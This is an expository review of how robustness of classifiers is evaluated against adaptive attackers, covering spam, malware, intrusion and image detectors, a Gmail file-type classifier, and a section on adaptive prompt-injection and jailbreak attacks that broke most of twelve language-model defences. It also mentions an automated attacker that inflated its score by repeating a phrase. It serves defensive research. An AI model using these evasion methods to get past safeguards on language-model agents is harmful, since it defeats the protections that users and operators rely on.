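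The developer chooses a setting, $\gamma$, that controls how closely the detector follows individual training packets. With no planted packets, $\gamma=0.5$ did slightly better than $\gamma=0.01$. But once planted packets made up about 1% of the training data, $\gamma=0.5$ did worse, and its performance kept dropping as their share grew. A detector with a high $\gamma$ treats anything very close to a training packet as normal, even if that packet was planted. With $\gamma=0.01$, performance hardly changed until planted packets exceeded 30% of the training data.

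The detector trained on only 20,000 normal packets, so about 200 planted packets were enough to reach 1%. The web server in the study received around 340,000 packets a day, so if the detector had trained on a full day's traffic, 1% would have been about 3,400.

The two kinds of experiment also differ in whether the attacker acts before or after training ends. The spammer and the impostor respond to a finished classifier, while the intruder acts before the final round of training and doesn't adapt the intrusions afterwards. An intruder who also disguised them might do more damage.

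### When the curves cross

The choice between two classifiers can depend on the expected attack strength. In an invented example, spam filters A and B have the same false positive rate, and the table shows their detection rates against spammers who change different numbers of words.

| Words changed | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 98% | 90% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Filter B | 93% | 88% | 80% | 60% | 10% |

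The curves cross between five and six words. If spammers never change more than five, A is the better filter, and if they usually change ten, B is. Real spammers differ, so let $\pi(s)$ be the share of spam with strength $s$ and $D(s)$ the detection rate at that strength. The overall detection rate is

$$\sum_s \pi(s)\,D(s).$$

If half the spam is unaltered and the other half has ten changed words, filter A catches 79% of it and filter B catches 86.5%. A does better at five changes, which is the average, so testing both filters only at that strength would have led to the wrong choice. If all altered spam has ten changes, B is better when altered messages make up more than a fifth of the spam.

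This calculation assumes that spammers behave the same way whichever filter they face. But a spammer who wants half of all messages to get through has to change about 12 words against A and 24 against B. The curves also show how many changes are needed to reach a given success rate, which may be more useful to someone who knows roughly how many words can be changed before a sales message stops working.

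Classifiers are likely to change rank as attacks grow stronger wherever protection against attacks reduces ordinary accuracy. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) notes that defences for malware detectors often have this effect. The usual ranking of image classifiers fixes how much attackers can change each image and applies AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (*Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026) varied the permitted amount of change, 17 of 20 defences for a standard collection of small images moved at least five places.

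Competitions that rank classifiers at a single attack strength can overlook how they perform against weaker attacks. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android malware detectors, which had to keep their false positive rate at or below 1%. The organisers measured detection rates with 0, 25, 50 and 100 changed features, but chose the winner by the result at 100. A detector that led at 25 and 50 could therefore lose to one that led only at 100.

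Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area for an imaginary defence that does as well on each image as the best real one. Every defence has the same divisor, so the ranking depends only on the areas. This avoids picking a single strength, but it gives equal weight to every strength up to the point where even the imaginary defence fails on every image. In the invented example, with straight lines between the points, filter A has the higher average detection rate from 0 to 5 words (94% against 90.5%), but filter B has the higher average from 0 to 40 words (57% against 36%). The ranking can therefore depend on where the axis ends. The researchers advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

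### What to put on the horizontal axis

Attack budgets come in two kinds. One limits what the attacker may do to an item, such as how many words to change. The other limits how hard the attacker searches for the best change, measured in queries or computing time. A limit on queries is realistic when the attacker can only query the classifier. When attackers know the classifier's internals and have plenty of computing power, a limit on the search mostly reflects how long the evaluator was willing to run it.

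In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that a short attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. They tested 42 networks that turn images into numbers for other systems to use. They kept the limit on pixel changes the same and varied only the number of steps the attack spent searching for a harmful change. Of the images one network classified correctly without an attack, it still got 60.1% right after a 10-step attack but only 8.4% after a 200-step attack. Another network lost only two percentage points between the two attacks. The longer attacks took 41 hours on graphics processors and the shorter ones about two, so evaluators have a reason to stop early.

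Seventeen networks lost at least 20 points between the 10-step attack and the long one. A better predictor of these losses than the 10-step score was how much more damage 10 steps did than a single step, relative to the damage predicted from the network's response to tiny changes. If an evaluator had time to retest only 11 networks, all 11 chosen by this measure would be among the 17. Choosing the networks with the lowest or highest 10-step scores would work no better than chance. Huang and colleagues found only five of the 17 by ranking on survival rate after 10 steps, about as many as a random choice would find.

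Units that limit changes to an item also have problems. Counting changed words overstates the effort of swapping in synonyms, such as "cash" for "money". Added bytes are easy to count in a program file, but a malware author may find it easier to add a million bytes that never run than to change one instruction that does. For images, a budget can limit the largest change to any pixel, the number of changed pixels or the overall size of the change. On the small images, the defence that Scionis and colleagues ranked first under a limit on the largest change came between 13th and 16th out of 20 under their other three measures.

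The word "query" has several meanings. For a spammer, it is a trial email. In many tests of image classifiers, it also includes each calculation of how the output responds to small changes in the input, which requires access to the network's internals. Two attacks that use the same number of queries can also change an item by very different amounts. *DroidBreaker* (2026), which reports attacks on Android malware detectors at several query budgets, found that its attack needed between a tenth and a thirtieth as many changes to an app as a rival attack.

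It also multiplies each success rate by the average share of altered apps that still work, to correct for those that don't. The result is only an estimate. If 80% of altered apps evade a detector and 50% still work, the product is 40%, but the share that do both could be from 30% to 50%.

Money would make a useful common unit, because attackers compare what an attack costs with what it earns. Suppose a service requires a confirmed phone number for every account and closes an account after 100 trial messages. An attacker who needs 10,000 trials has to open 100 accounts. At the average prices the Cambridge researchers found, the confirmations would cost $26 with American numbers and $493 with Japanese ones. A defender could use such prices to relabel a curve's query axis in dollars, but would have to update the labels whenever prices changed.

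### Why a weak attack flatters the classifier

Suppose the evaluator has chosen a sensible unit and range. The curve still depends on how good the simulated attack is. Let $D^*(s)$ be the detection rate against the best possible attack of strength $s$, and $D_a(s)$ the rate against the attack $a$ that the evaluator used. Then

$$D^*(s)\le D_a(s)$$

for every attack $a$, so a measured curve is only an upper bound on the classifier's performance against the strongest attacker. Running several attacks and counting an item as missed if any of them succeeds brings the curve down towards the true one, but nobody can tell from the curve how far it still has to fall.

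Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 case in which the developers of a detector for malicious PDF files reported that their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of files. The developers suspected that the detector was robust because its decision rule was nonlinear and therefore hard to reverse, but their attack was suited to linear classifiers. Other researchers soon designed an attack that followed the slope of a nonlinear classifier's score, and a year later the developers used it to show that detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

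Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save computing time when a new defence has to beat an old one. The evaluator first tests the new defence with a small query budget. If its curve is already below the one the old defence obtained with a large budget, the evaluator can reject it, since more queries can only lower its curve further. This rule works for that benchmark, but it doesn't prove that the old defence is stronger. Each curve is only an upper bound on robustness, and a new kind of attack might lower the old defence's curve too. Proof would require a lower bound for the old defence, like the one that monotone classifiers have against attackers who only add features.

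An attack can also be weak because of how somebody programmed it. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers and allowed each 2,000 queries per image. Let $\rho_a(\epsilon)$ be the classifier's accuracy when attack $a$ may make changes of size $\epsilon$, and let $\rho_*$ be the accuracy that results from using the most successful attack on each image. With $\epsilon_0$ for the size at which $\rho_*$ reaches zero, an attack's score is

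$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0-\int_0^{\epsilon_0}\rho_a(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0-\int_0^{\epsilon_0}\rho_*(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}.$$

An attack scores 0 if it never succeeds within that range and 1 if it matches the best result on every image. No attack scored 1, which is a reason to use more than one attack.

One attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in its original version but only 26% in a popular software library's version. The library's version started the search five times instead of once, so it used up its queries before trying small changes. In another comparison, the original version scored 36.2% and a different library's version scored 95.9%, apparently because the two measured progress towards a wrong answer differently. An evaluator who used the weaker version in either case would have overestimated the robustness of every classifier tested with it.

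Some of these faults are easy to detect. An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn it into a picture of something else, so an attack that often fails under those conditions isn't working properly. One library's version of the BB attack succeeded on only about 40% of the small images even with no limit. Cinà and colleagues also found programs that crashed on certain inputs.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), published after the benchmark appeared, still describes unequal computing budgets, unchecked implementations of published attacks and incompatible measures of success as recurring faults in robustness tests. A shared benchmark can correct for all three, but only among the attacks it contains. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 defences using only attacks that rely on the classifier's gradient, and they warn that such attacks don't fairly test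 a defence that hides its gradient or has parts without one.

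## Testing with attacks designed for the classifier

The attacks in a shared benchmark are older than the classifier it tests, so a developer can study them, train on them and adjust the threshold until the classifier catches them. In the extreme case, a detector could store the text of every attack in the benchmark and flag only exact copies. It would catch them all with no false positives, but would miss any attack with one changed word. Replaying known attacks therefore mostly measures how well a classifier detects attacks its developer could prepare for. It doesn't test the classifier against attackers who adapt to it, because nobody rewrites the attacks once the classifier is finished.

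Testers design an adaptive attack after the classifier is finished, using what they learn about how it works. Image recognition researchers learned over several years how much such attacks change test results.

### Ten, nine and thirteen defences

Changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. By 2017, several groups had built detectors for such pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of them. One detector for images of handwritten digits caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know it was there. It caught none by an attacker who knew the detector and designed attacks to evade it, which required changing the images only about 10% more. Five of the ten detectors gave no protection against informed attackers, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. Even against uninformed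 attackers, six did much worse than their developers had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the usual ones.

The next wave of defences interfered with the attacker's search. Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which shows how the classifier's output responds to a small change in each pixel. Some defences processed the image in abrupt steps that have no useful gradient. Others added randomness, or passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on effects of this kind, and attacks using approximate or averaged gradients defeated six of those completely and one partly. The sample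 included every paper at the conference that claimed to withstand fully informed attackers without offering a proof, so the count can't have been inflated by choosing easy targets.

The other two defences used adversarial training, which means training a classifier on images altered to fool it. The better of the two still labelled 47% of attacked images correctly.

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested 13 of these defences, chosen from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and got past all 13. Many developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence, so it wasn't adapted to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those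 in the original papers. They conclude that the developers' tests hadn't shown the ideas behind the defences to work, but not that those ideas were worthless.

### Standard suites and the state of the leaderboard

Designing an attack for every defence takes time and skill. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that can be run without adjustment. Three of the attacks use full access to the network, and the fourth uses only its outputs. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and didn't claim it was the strongest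 possible attack.

The leaderboard *RobustBench* ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its organisers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, since developers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 models on the leaderboard, in four categories. The largest category uses the standard collection of small images and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. The most robust model in this category labels 75.3% of attacked images correctly. Accuracy has improved since 2018, when Athalye and colleagues' best result under almost the same limit was 47%, but the newest entries in the category date from 2024.

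Robustness also reduces ordinary accuracy. The same model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary classifier manages 99.5%. Averaged over all the models in each category, the gap ranges from 8 to 29 points, partly because robust models often use older network designs. Robust models trail ordinary networks of the same or a similar design by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that adversarial training works poorly for large models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

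### What an adaptive test involves

Testers begin by putting the whole defence into the attacker's objective. Suppose an attack works only if the classifier mislabels an image and a separate detector lets it through. Let $m_C(x)$ be positive when the classifier is wrong about image $x$, and $m_D(x)$ positive when the detector passes it. A search that maximises the sum of the two may prefer an image with values of 5 and −1, which the detector catches, to one with values of 1 and 1, which succeeds. The testers can avoid this by maximising the smaller value:

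$$\max_{x'}\ \min\{m_C(x'),\,m_D(x')\}.$$

This objective is positive exactly when the attack works. Tramèr and colleagues found that many developers had chosen objectives without this property, so even a perfect search could have ended in a failed attack. They also recommend looking for the one or two components that a complicated defence really depends on.

The testers then try more than one search method. Following gradients is usually fastest, but where a defence has made gradients useless, a method that uses only the classifier's outputs may do better. Testers should also raise the attack budget until further increases stop helping, although this check alone can be misleading. Croce and Hein found that a common attack with a fixed step size stopped improving after a few steps, however many more they allowed. Their own version shortens its steps when progress stalls.

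When an attack fails, the testers have to find out whether the defence stopped it or the search got stuck. Croce and Hein give a neat example of a stuck search. Let $z_i$ be a network's score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability it derives from the scores, with $y$ for the right class. A common attack follows the gradient

$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla z_i.$$

If the network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is almost 1 and every other $p_i$ is almost 0, so the computer rounds the whole expression to zero. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 has this effect without changing any decision. One published model had such large scores that the attack hardly worked on it. When Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant, the same attack succeeded much more often.

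Carlini and Wagner ran into a similar problem with one of the ten detectors they tested. It ran the network many times with random parts switched off, and rejected images on which the answers varied. The detector still caught 60% of the images altered by their first informed attack, and would have seemed fairly robust if they had stopped there. They then worked out that their objective varied too widely in size for the search to make progress, wrote a better one, and succeeded 98% of the time. This was also the only detector they didn't consider completely broken, since on colour images the attacker had to make changes about five times as large, though still too small to see.

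Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack's search is stuck. A one-step attack may beat a many-step one, or an attacker who sees only outputs may beat one with full access. Random guessing may find altered images that the search missed, or success may not rise when the testers permit larger changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that automatically looks for such signs before it attacks. Its developers tried it on ten models from the leaderboard. These checks can reveal a bad test, but they can't rule one out.

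### Twelve defences for language models

Developers of defences for language models mostly went back to replaying known attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) describes this as worse than the practice in image recognition ten years earlier. The paper reports adaptive attacks on 12 recent defences, some meant to stop prompt injections and others meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

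The researchers used four kinds of search. One followed gradients, and one trained a language model by rewarding it for attempts that came closer to succeeding. Another had a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was a public contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. For each of the 12 defences, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work and mostly used the benchmark from the defence's original paper, so the results don't rank the defences against each other.

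One defence, MetaSecAlign, is a language model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its developers had reported that known attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the rewriting search succeeded 96% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs an agent a second time with a hidden substitute task and checks whether it takes the same actions. Against one model protected by MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked and 95% of the time when the attacker had read the paper and the code, so keeping the design secret would have stopped about one attack in five.

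Four of the 12 defences were filters against prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues tested them in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles messages, calendars and travel bookings. They used 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks, and counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task. The search could make up to 800 queries for each pair and had access to the filter's confidence score. The table compares the search with a standard attack from AgentDojo. "Queries" is the median number before the first success, excluding pairs where the search never succeeded.

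| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro: known attack | Adaptive attack | Queries | GPT-5 Mini: known attack | Adaptive attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |

The GPT-5 Mini columns show best why replaying known attacks is a poor test. The standard attack never works on that model, even with no filter, so it can't distinguish a good filter from a useless one. The adaptive attack does reveal differences between filters, since PIGuard and Model Armor lowered its success rate considerably while PromptGuard had no effect. The figures for Protect AI leave out some of the attacker's tasks, so its 81% isn't directly comparable with the 75%. With only 80 combinations, differences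 of a few points may be due to chance.

An attack succeeds here only if it gets past the filter and the agent then follows it, so the quarter of cases in which GPT-5 Mini resisted on its own are not evidence that a filter works. PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but it also interfered with ordinary work. With no attacker present, Gemini completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a filter, 72% with PromptGuard, 59% with Model Armor, and only 39% with PIGuard or Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would hold up as well if it were tuned to a tolerable false positive rate.

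In the contest, people and the rewriting search attacked 29 cases in common. As a group, the contestants broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. Only three contestants tried every case. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The group's perfect score partly reflects its size, since a case counted as broken if any one person succeeded, while the search had only one run at each case.

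Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which the agent settles on a plan before it reads any untrusted text. Because the plan is already set, an injected instruction could not change what the agent does in most of the 80 combinations. Like a monotone classifier facing an attacker who can only add features, such an agent is safe by construction against one kind of attack, but it can handle only tasks that it can plan in advance. The 12 failures are strong evidence against defences that depend on recognising or resisting an attack, but not against designs like this one.

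### Detectors built with adaptive attackers in mind

Some developers now expect such tests. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a filter that judges each sentence by how well it fits its surroundings. An instruction to pay an invoice is normal if the user asked the agent to pay the bills, and suspicious in a restaurant review. Let $\phi$ turn text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If $z$ is the user's request together with the retrieved text, and $z_{-j}$ is the same without sentence $j$, then the filter looks at the sentence by itself and also at

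$$\phi(z)-\phi(z_{-j}),$$

which is the difference the sentence makes to the whole. Attackers can reword an instruction freely, much as spammers replace "money" with "cash", but they can't so easily make it belong in a restaurant review.

The developers also trained the filter on reworded attacks. A language model produced these without seeing how the filter responded, so they were much weaker than the attacks in the final test. The developers chose this method partly to save computing time, and they also warn that training on an existing adaptive benchmark would only teach the filter that benchmark. They then tested the filter on AgentDojo's known attacks, on longer tasks with unfamiliar tools and goals, and on adaptive attacks generated separately for each defence. It stopped more attacks than existing defences, allowed more ordinary tasks to be completed, or both. Varying the share of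 reworded attacks in the training data let the developers trade some usefulness for security, and the best balance varied by type of task. The attacker in these tests could experiment on the protected agent but didn't know the filter's internals, so a better-informed attacker might do more damage.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check an image classifier's answers, using altered images designed to fool both networks. They then attacked this detector and four simpler ones, targeting each detector's own score. At thresholds that wrongly rejected about 5% of normal images, the simpler detectors accepted 97% to 100% of the altered images that had already fooled the classifier, while the new one accepted 51% to 57%. On one image collection, the new detector accepted 54% of these images when trained against adaptive attacks and 99.8% without that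 training.

The new detector did about equally well against three search methods, two of which its training hadn't included, but all three had the same limit on the change to any single colour value. When the limit applied to the overall size of the change instead, the detector accepted about 95% of altered images in two of the three collections and 38% in the third. Image size may partly explain the difference between collections. The first two have images of 32 by 32 pixels, where changing every colour value by the maximum of 8/255 gives an overall change of 1.74, and the new limit was 3. The third has images of 96 by 96 pixels, where the same calculation gives 5.2, so the new limit was tighter than the old one if the researchers kept the images at full size. Evaluations therefore need to test several kinds of change as well as several search methods, and the limits on those changes need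 to be comparable.

### Having an AI agent design the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked against all 13 defences. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed suite of attacks, but it doesn't rule out a program that reads about a defence and writes a new attack for it. Language models can now attempt this.

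Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can break defences for image classifiers. They searched more than 600,000 research papers and found 211 that proposed sufficiently different defences and came with code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours' work, which left 51 working versions of defences from 46 papers. They added 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. The agent receives a description of a defence and its code, and must produce altered images that get past the defence. A program can score the attack without a judge by counting how many images the defended classifier still gets right.

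In the first version of the study, in March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. In the conference version later that year, Carlini and colleagues raised this to 37% by combining several agents. The combination also broke 87% of the course exercises. Results on the exercises poorly predicted results on real research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises (75% and 79%), but Sonnet broke only 13% of the real defences, while Opus 4 broke 30%.

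These models are now well over a year old, so 37% is best read as a minimum for what agents can do. Published attacks had already broken some of the defences, and an agent may have memorised them. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, because giving an agent the published attack hardly improved its results. They also caution that a successful attack doesn't prove the original defence is broken, because their reproduction of it may be weaker. Still, even an agent that finds a third of the weaknesses is useful to a developer, because it can run before a human expert spends any time on the problem.

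### Does the test resemble a real attacker?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. One objection is that a defence that costs $10,000 to beat may be good protection for something worth $100. Nasr and colleagues reply that some security, such as encryption, does depend on how much computation an attack needs, but that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors isn't in that class.

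Their own data suggest a better reply, which is to report how much effort the attack took. The search was allowed 800 queries but usually stopped improving after 100 or 200. When it succeeded against a filter, the median was between 21 and 82 queries, which would deter few attackers.

The medians need care, however, because they leave out the failures. For GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard, the table gives a median of 82 queries, but the search failed in just over half of the cases, so the median over all of them is more than 800. Let $Q_i$ be the number of queries before the first success in case $i$, and count it as infinite if there was none. The share of the $n$ cases broken within $q$ queries is

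$$A(q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[Q_i\le q].$$

A plot of $A(q)$ includes the failures. For Gemini without a filter, the search had succeeded in half of all cases after 13 queries. With PIGuard, it had succeeded in only about 36% after 46 queries. These figures describe the filter's effect better than either the 0% from the known attack or the 71% at the end of the search.

The number of queries still doesn't measure effort, because a program can send hundreds while a person writes one. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing people and programs on that basis. Testers could also report the money spent and the hours worked, including the time it took to understand the defence. But the first attacker spends most of that time and money, and anyone who copies the attack needs very little of either. The effort needed to find an attack is therefore a better guide to how soon a defence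 will fail than to how often attackers will use the attack afterwards.

A second complaint is that nobody can repeat a test that depends on people. For one pair of tasks in the contest, for example, contestants attacked six versions of various models with and without the PromptGuard filter. For five of the six, a larger share of attempts succeeded with the filter in place. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter that only blocks text can hardly have made the attack easier, so the difference probably comes from who took part and what they had already learned. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, add that companies often change their models without saying so, so even an automated test may give a different result a month later.

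Failed attacks are harder to draw conclusions from than successful ones. If a contestant gets past a filter, others can confirm it by running the same attempt on the same version, but if 500 people fail, it is hard to know whether another 500 would have succeeded. Nasr and colleagues recommend using both people and automated searches, and ask developers to release their defences in a form that outsiders can easily try. They also don't want their attacks to become the next standard test, since a defence built to stop those attacks would again have been tested only against known attacks.

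The hardest objection is that an attack's success can be hard to define. An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but Rando and colleagues point out that the goal of an attack on a language model is often as vague as getting a harmful answer, and that researchers usually use another language model to judge whether the attack succeeded. Such judges may count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless. An attack that gets past the defence can also get past the judge, and is then counted as a failure. A developer who used the judge as a filter would get a perfect score, because the filter would block every answer the judge counts as harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand because one of their automated attackers had learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase, which told them nothing about the defence.

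Filters against prompt injection are easier to score than defences against jailbreaks, because the simulated workplace records whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file. The automatic scoring still sometimes went wrong, and human judges had to settle contestants' appeals. Rando and colleagues advise researchers who want to measure progress to choose narrow problems with clear outcomes. They acknowledge the opposing view that the problems are vague because researchers are finally working on real threats, and that a combination of imperfect defences may be enough in practice. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they consider filters useful for stopping unskilled attackers. Many of those attackers copy what has worked before, so replaying known attacks is a fair test of how well a filter stops them.

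## Attacks that must work in practice, and tests over time

An attack on an image classifier always produces an image, because a computer can display any grid of colour values. Attacks on malware detectors are harder to carry out. A researcher can change the feature values that a detector extracts from a program and see whether the classification changes, but there may be no program with the new values, or the only such programs may be harmless. An evaluation that only changes feature values can therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger.

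### From feature values to a program that runs

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints that an attack on real files must meet. It can use only the changes available to the attacker, such as adding code but not removing any. It must preserve the behaviour the attacker needs, which testers can check by running the original and altered files. The result must look plausible to a person inspecting it. Finally, the changes must survive preprocessing, which is any automatic cleaning the defender does before classification, such as deleting code that can never run.

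Earlier attacks on malware detectors often failed one of these tests. One attack added entries to the list of permissions and components that every Android app declares, but a defender could undo it by deleting entries the app's code never used. Another attack broke most of the apps it altered.

Changing a real program also has side effects. Let $\varphi$ be the function that turns a program $z$ into its features $x$, and let $\delta$ be the change in features that the attacker wants. After a transformation $T$ of the program itself, the features are

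$$\varphi(T(z)) = x+\delta+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ stands for the features that change only because the program has to remain valid. Suppose a detector gives a malicious app 3 points and flags anything above zero. The attacker wants to add a calendar function that the detector scores at −4. On paper the total drops to −1 and the app passes. But the function needs a permission that the detector scores at +2, so the real app has a total of +1 and the detector still flags it. Side effects can also help the attacker, if the new code brings in other features that are typical of harmless apps.

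Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if a feature-level attack exists within the same limits. So if no permitted change to the feature values would evade a detector, no real program can evade it within those limits. The guarantee for monotone classifiers is an example of this reasoning. However, a successful attack on feature values shows only that a real attack may be possible.

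Ignoring the constraints therefore tends to overstate the risk, but measuring attacks in features can also understate it. Pierazzi and colleagues demonstrated this on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They attacked Drebin, a linear detector, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that limits the weight of each feature. Their program copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones. Each copied piece could add at most one permission, and not a dangerous one. Before any attack, Drebin caught 90% of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, and Sec-SVM caught 69%. The researchers altered only the apps that each detector had caught. Excluding apps on which their software crashed, the attack succeeded every time against both detectors and usually took under two minutes per app.

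Evading Sec-SVM did require adding more features, which its developers had treated as a sign of robustness. But a single piece of real code can carry many features. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM differed little in their overall statistics from those that evaded Drebin, so the extra features had required little extra work. The researchers checked that the altered apps installed and started, but did not test every execution path. To keep the malicious behaviour intact, they relied on the copied code never running.

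They also suggest that an attacker might get around monotone classifiers by starting with a harmless app and adding as little malicious code as possible. This can work only if the malicious code would score below the threshold by itself, since the combined app can't score lower than any of its parts.

### Thirteen bytes in a Gmail attachment

Most experiments on malware detectors use a researcher's copy of a detector. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, October 2025) reports a test of a detector that Gmail was using. Gmail first checks attachments for known malware, then sends each file to a scanner that specialises in its type. The researchers attacked Magika, a neural network that helps identify the type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to find malicious PDFs.

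Changing 13 bytes while keeping files valid was enough to make Magika, a file-type classifier, misidentify them 90% of the time across seven common formats. When the researchers ignored validity, 5 bytes were enough for the same success rate. Testing only without the validity requirement would therefore have made the attack look easier than it was, although the two figures come from different collections of files.

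A misidentified file still has to get past the rest of the system. The researchers got one malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own. They had to remove its file extension because Gmail appeared to send any file named as a PDF to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's result. The missing extension may prevent the recipient's computer from opening the file. The 90% is therefore a success rate against one component, and the study does not report one for Gmail as a whole.

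The researchers then developed a defence that scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the network processes them, and Google deployed it in Gmail. When the researchers tested it, attackers who trained 512 substitute networks and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

The figures before and after the defence describe attackers with different knowledge. The first attacker had an exact copy of the target, because Google had published Magika and Gmail was using the same version. The second had to prepare the attack on substitutes. Training a private version and not publishing it would have produced some of the improvement. In the test without file constraints, this cut the success rate at 10 changed bytes from about 90% to 35% for an attacker with one substitute, but attackers who trained more substitutes regained most of the loss. The key made training more substitutes much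 less effective. The design can be public as long as the key stays secret, which follows Kerckhoffs's principle. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who had full access to the system, or could try a very large number of files on it, might still succeed.

They also warn that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of effort. They checked only the files in the Gmail demonstration, not every format, to confirm that the malware still worked.

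### How real attackers evade classifiers

The attacks on the Android detectors and on Magika used gradients, but criminals seem to use simpler methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 web pages that had got past a phishing detector, possibly by design. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, reports that the pages relied on knowledge of phishing and on tricks such as cropping, masking and logo stretching. The team found that similarly crude methods fooled many of the image-reading models it tested.

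Network intrusion researchers have reached the same view. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that Apruzzese and colleagues could not find a real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can't see inside an intrusion detector or query it freely, and that many features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change one at will. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the detector.

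Some of the evidence for sophisticated attacks is also weaker than it looks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases described as real-world attacks, mostly from a public catalogue, and found that academics without malicious intent had carried out some of them. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks on companies' online image classifiers worked less well than research papers had reported. The papers gave success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but common mistakes in the experiments had inflated these results.

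Attackers may still use gradients despite this evidence. An evasive file doesn't reveal how its author designed it, and defenders may never find the attacks that work best. The 2026 paper on intrusion detection cites the 2023 study for its claim about real attackers, so it adds no newer cases. AI agents can now write some of these attacks for people who lack the skill, as the benchmark of broken image defences showed. The Gmail study also found a production system whose internals anyone could download.

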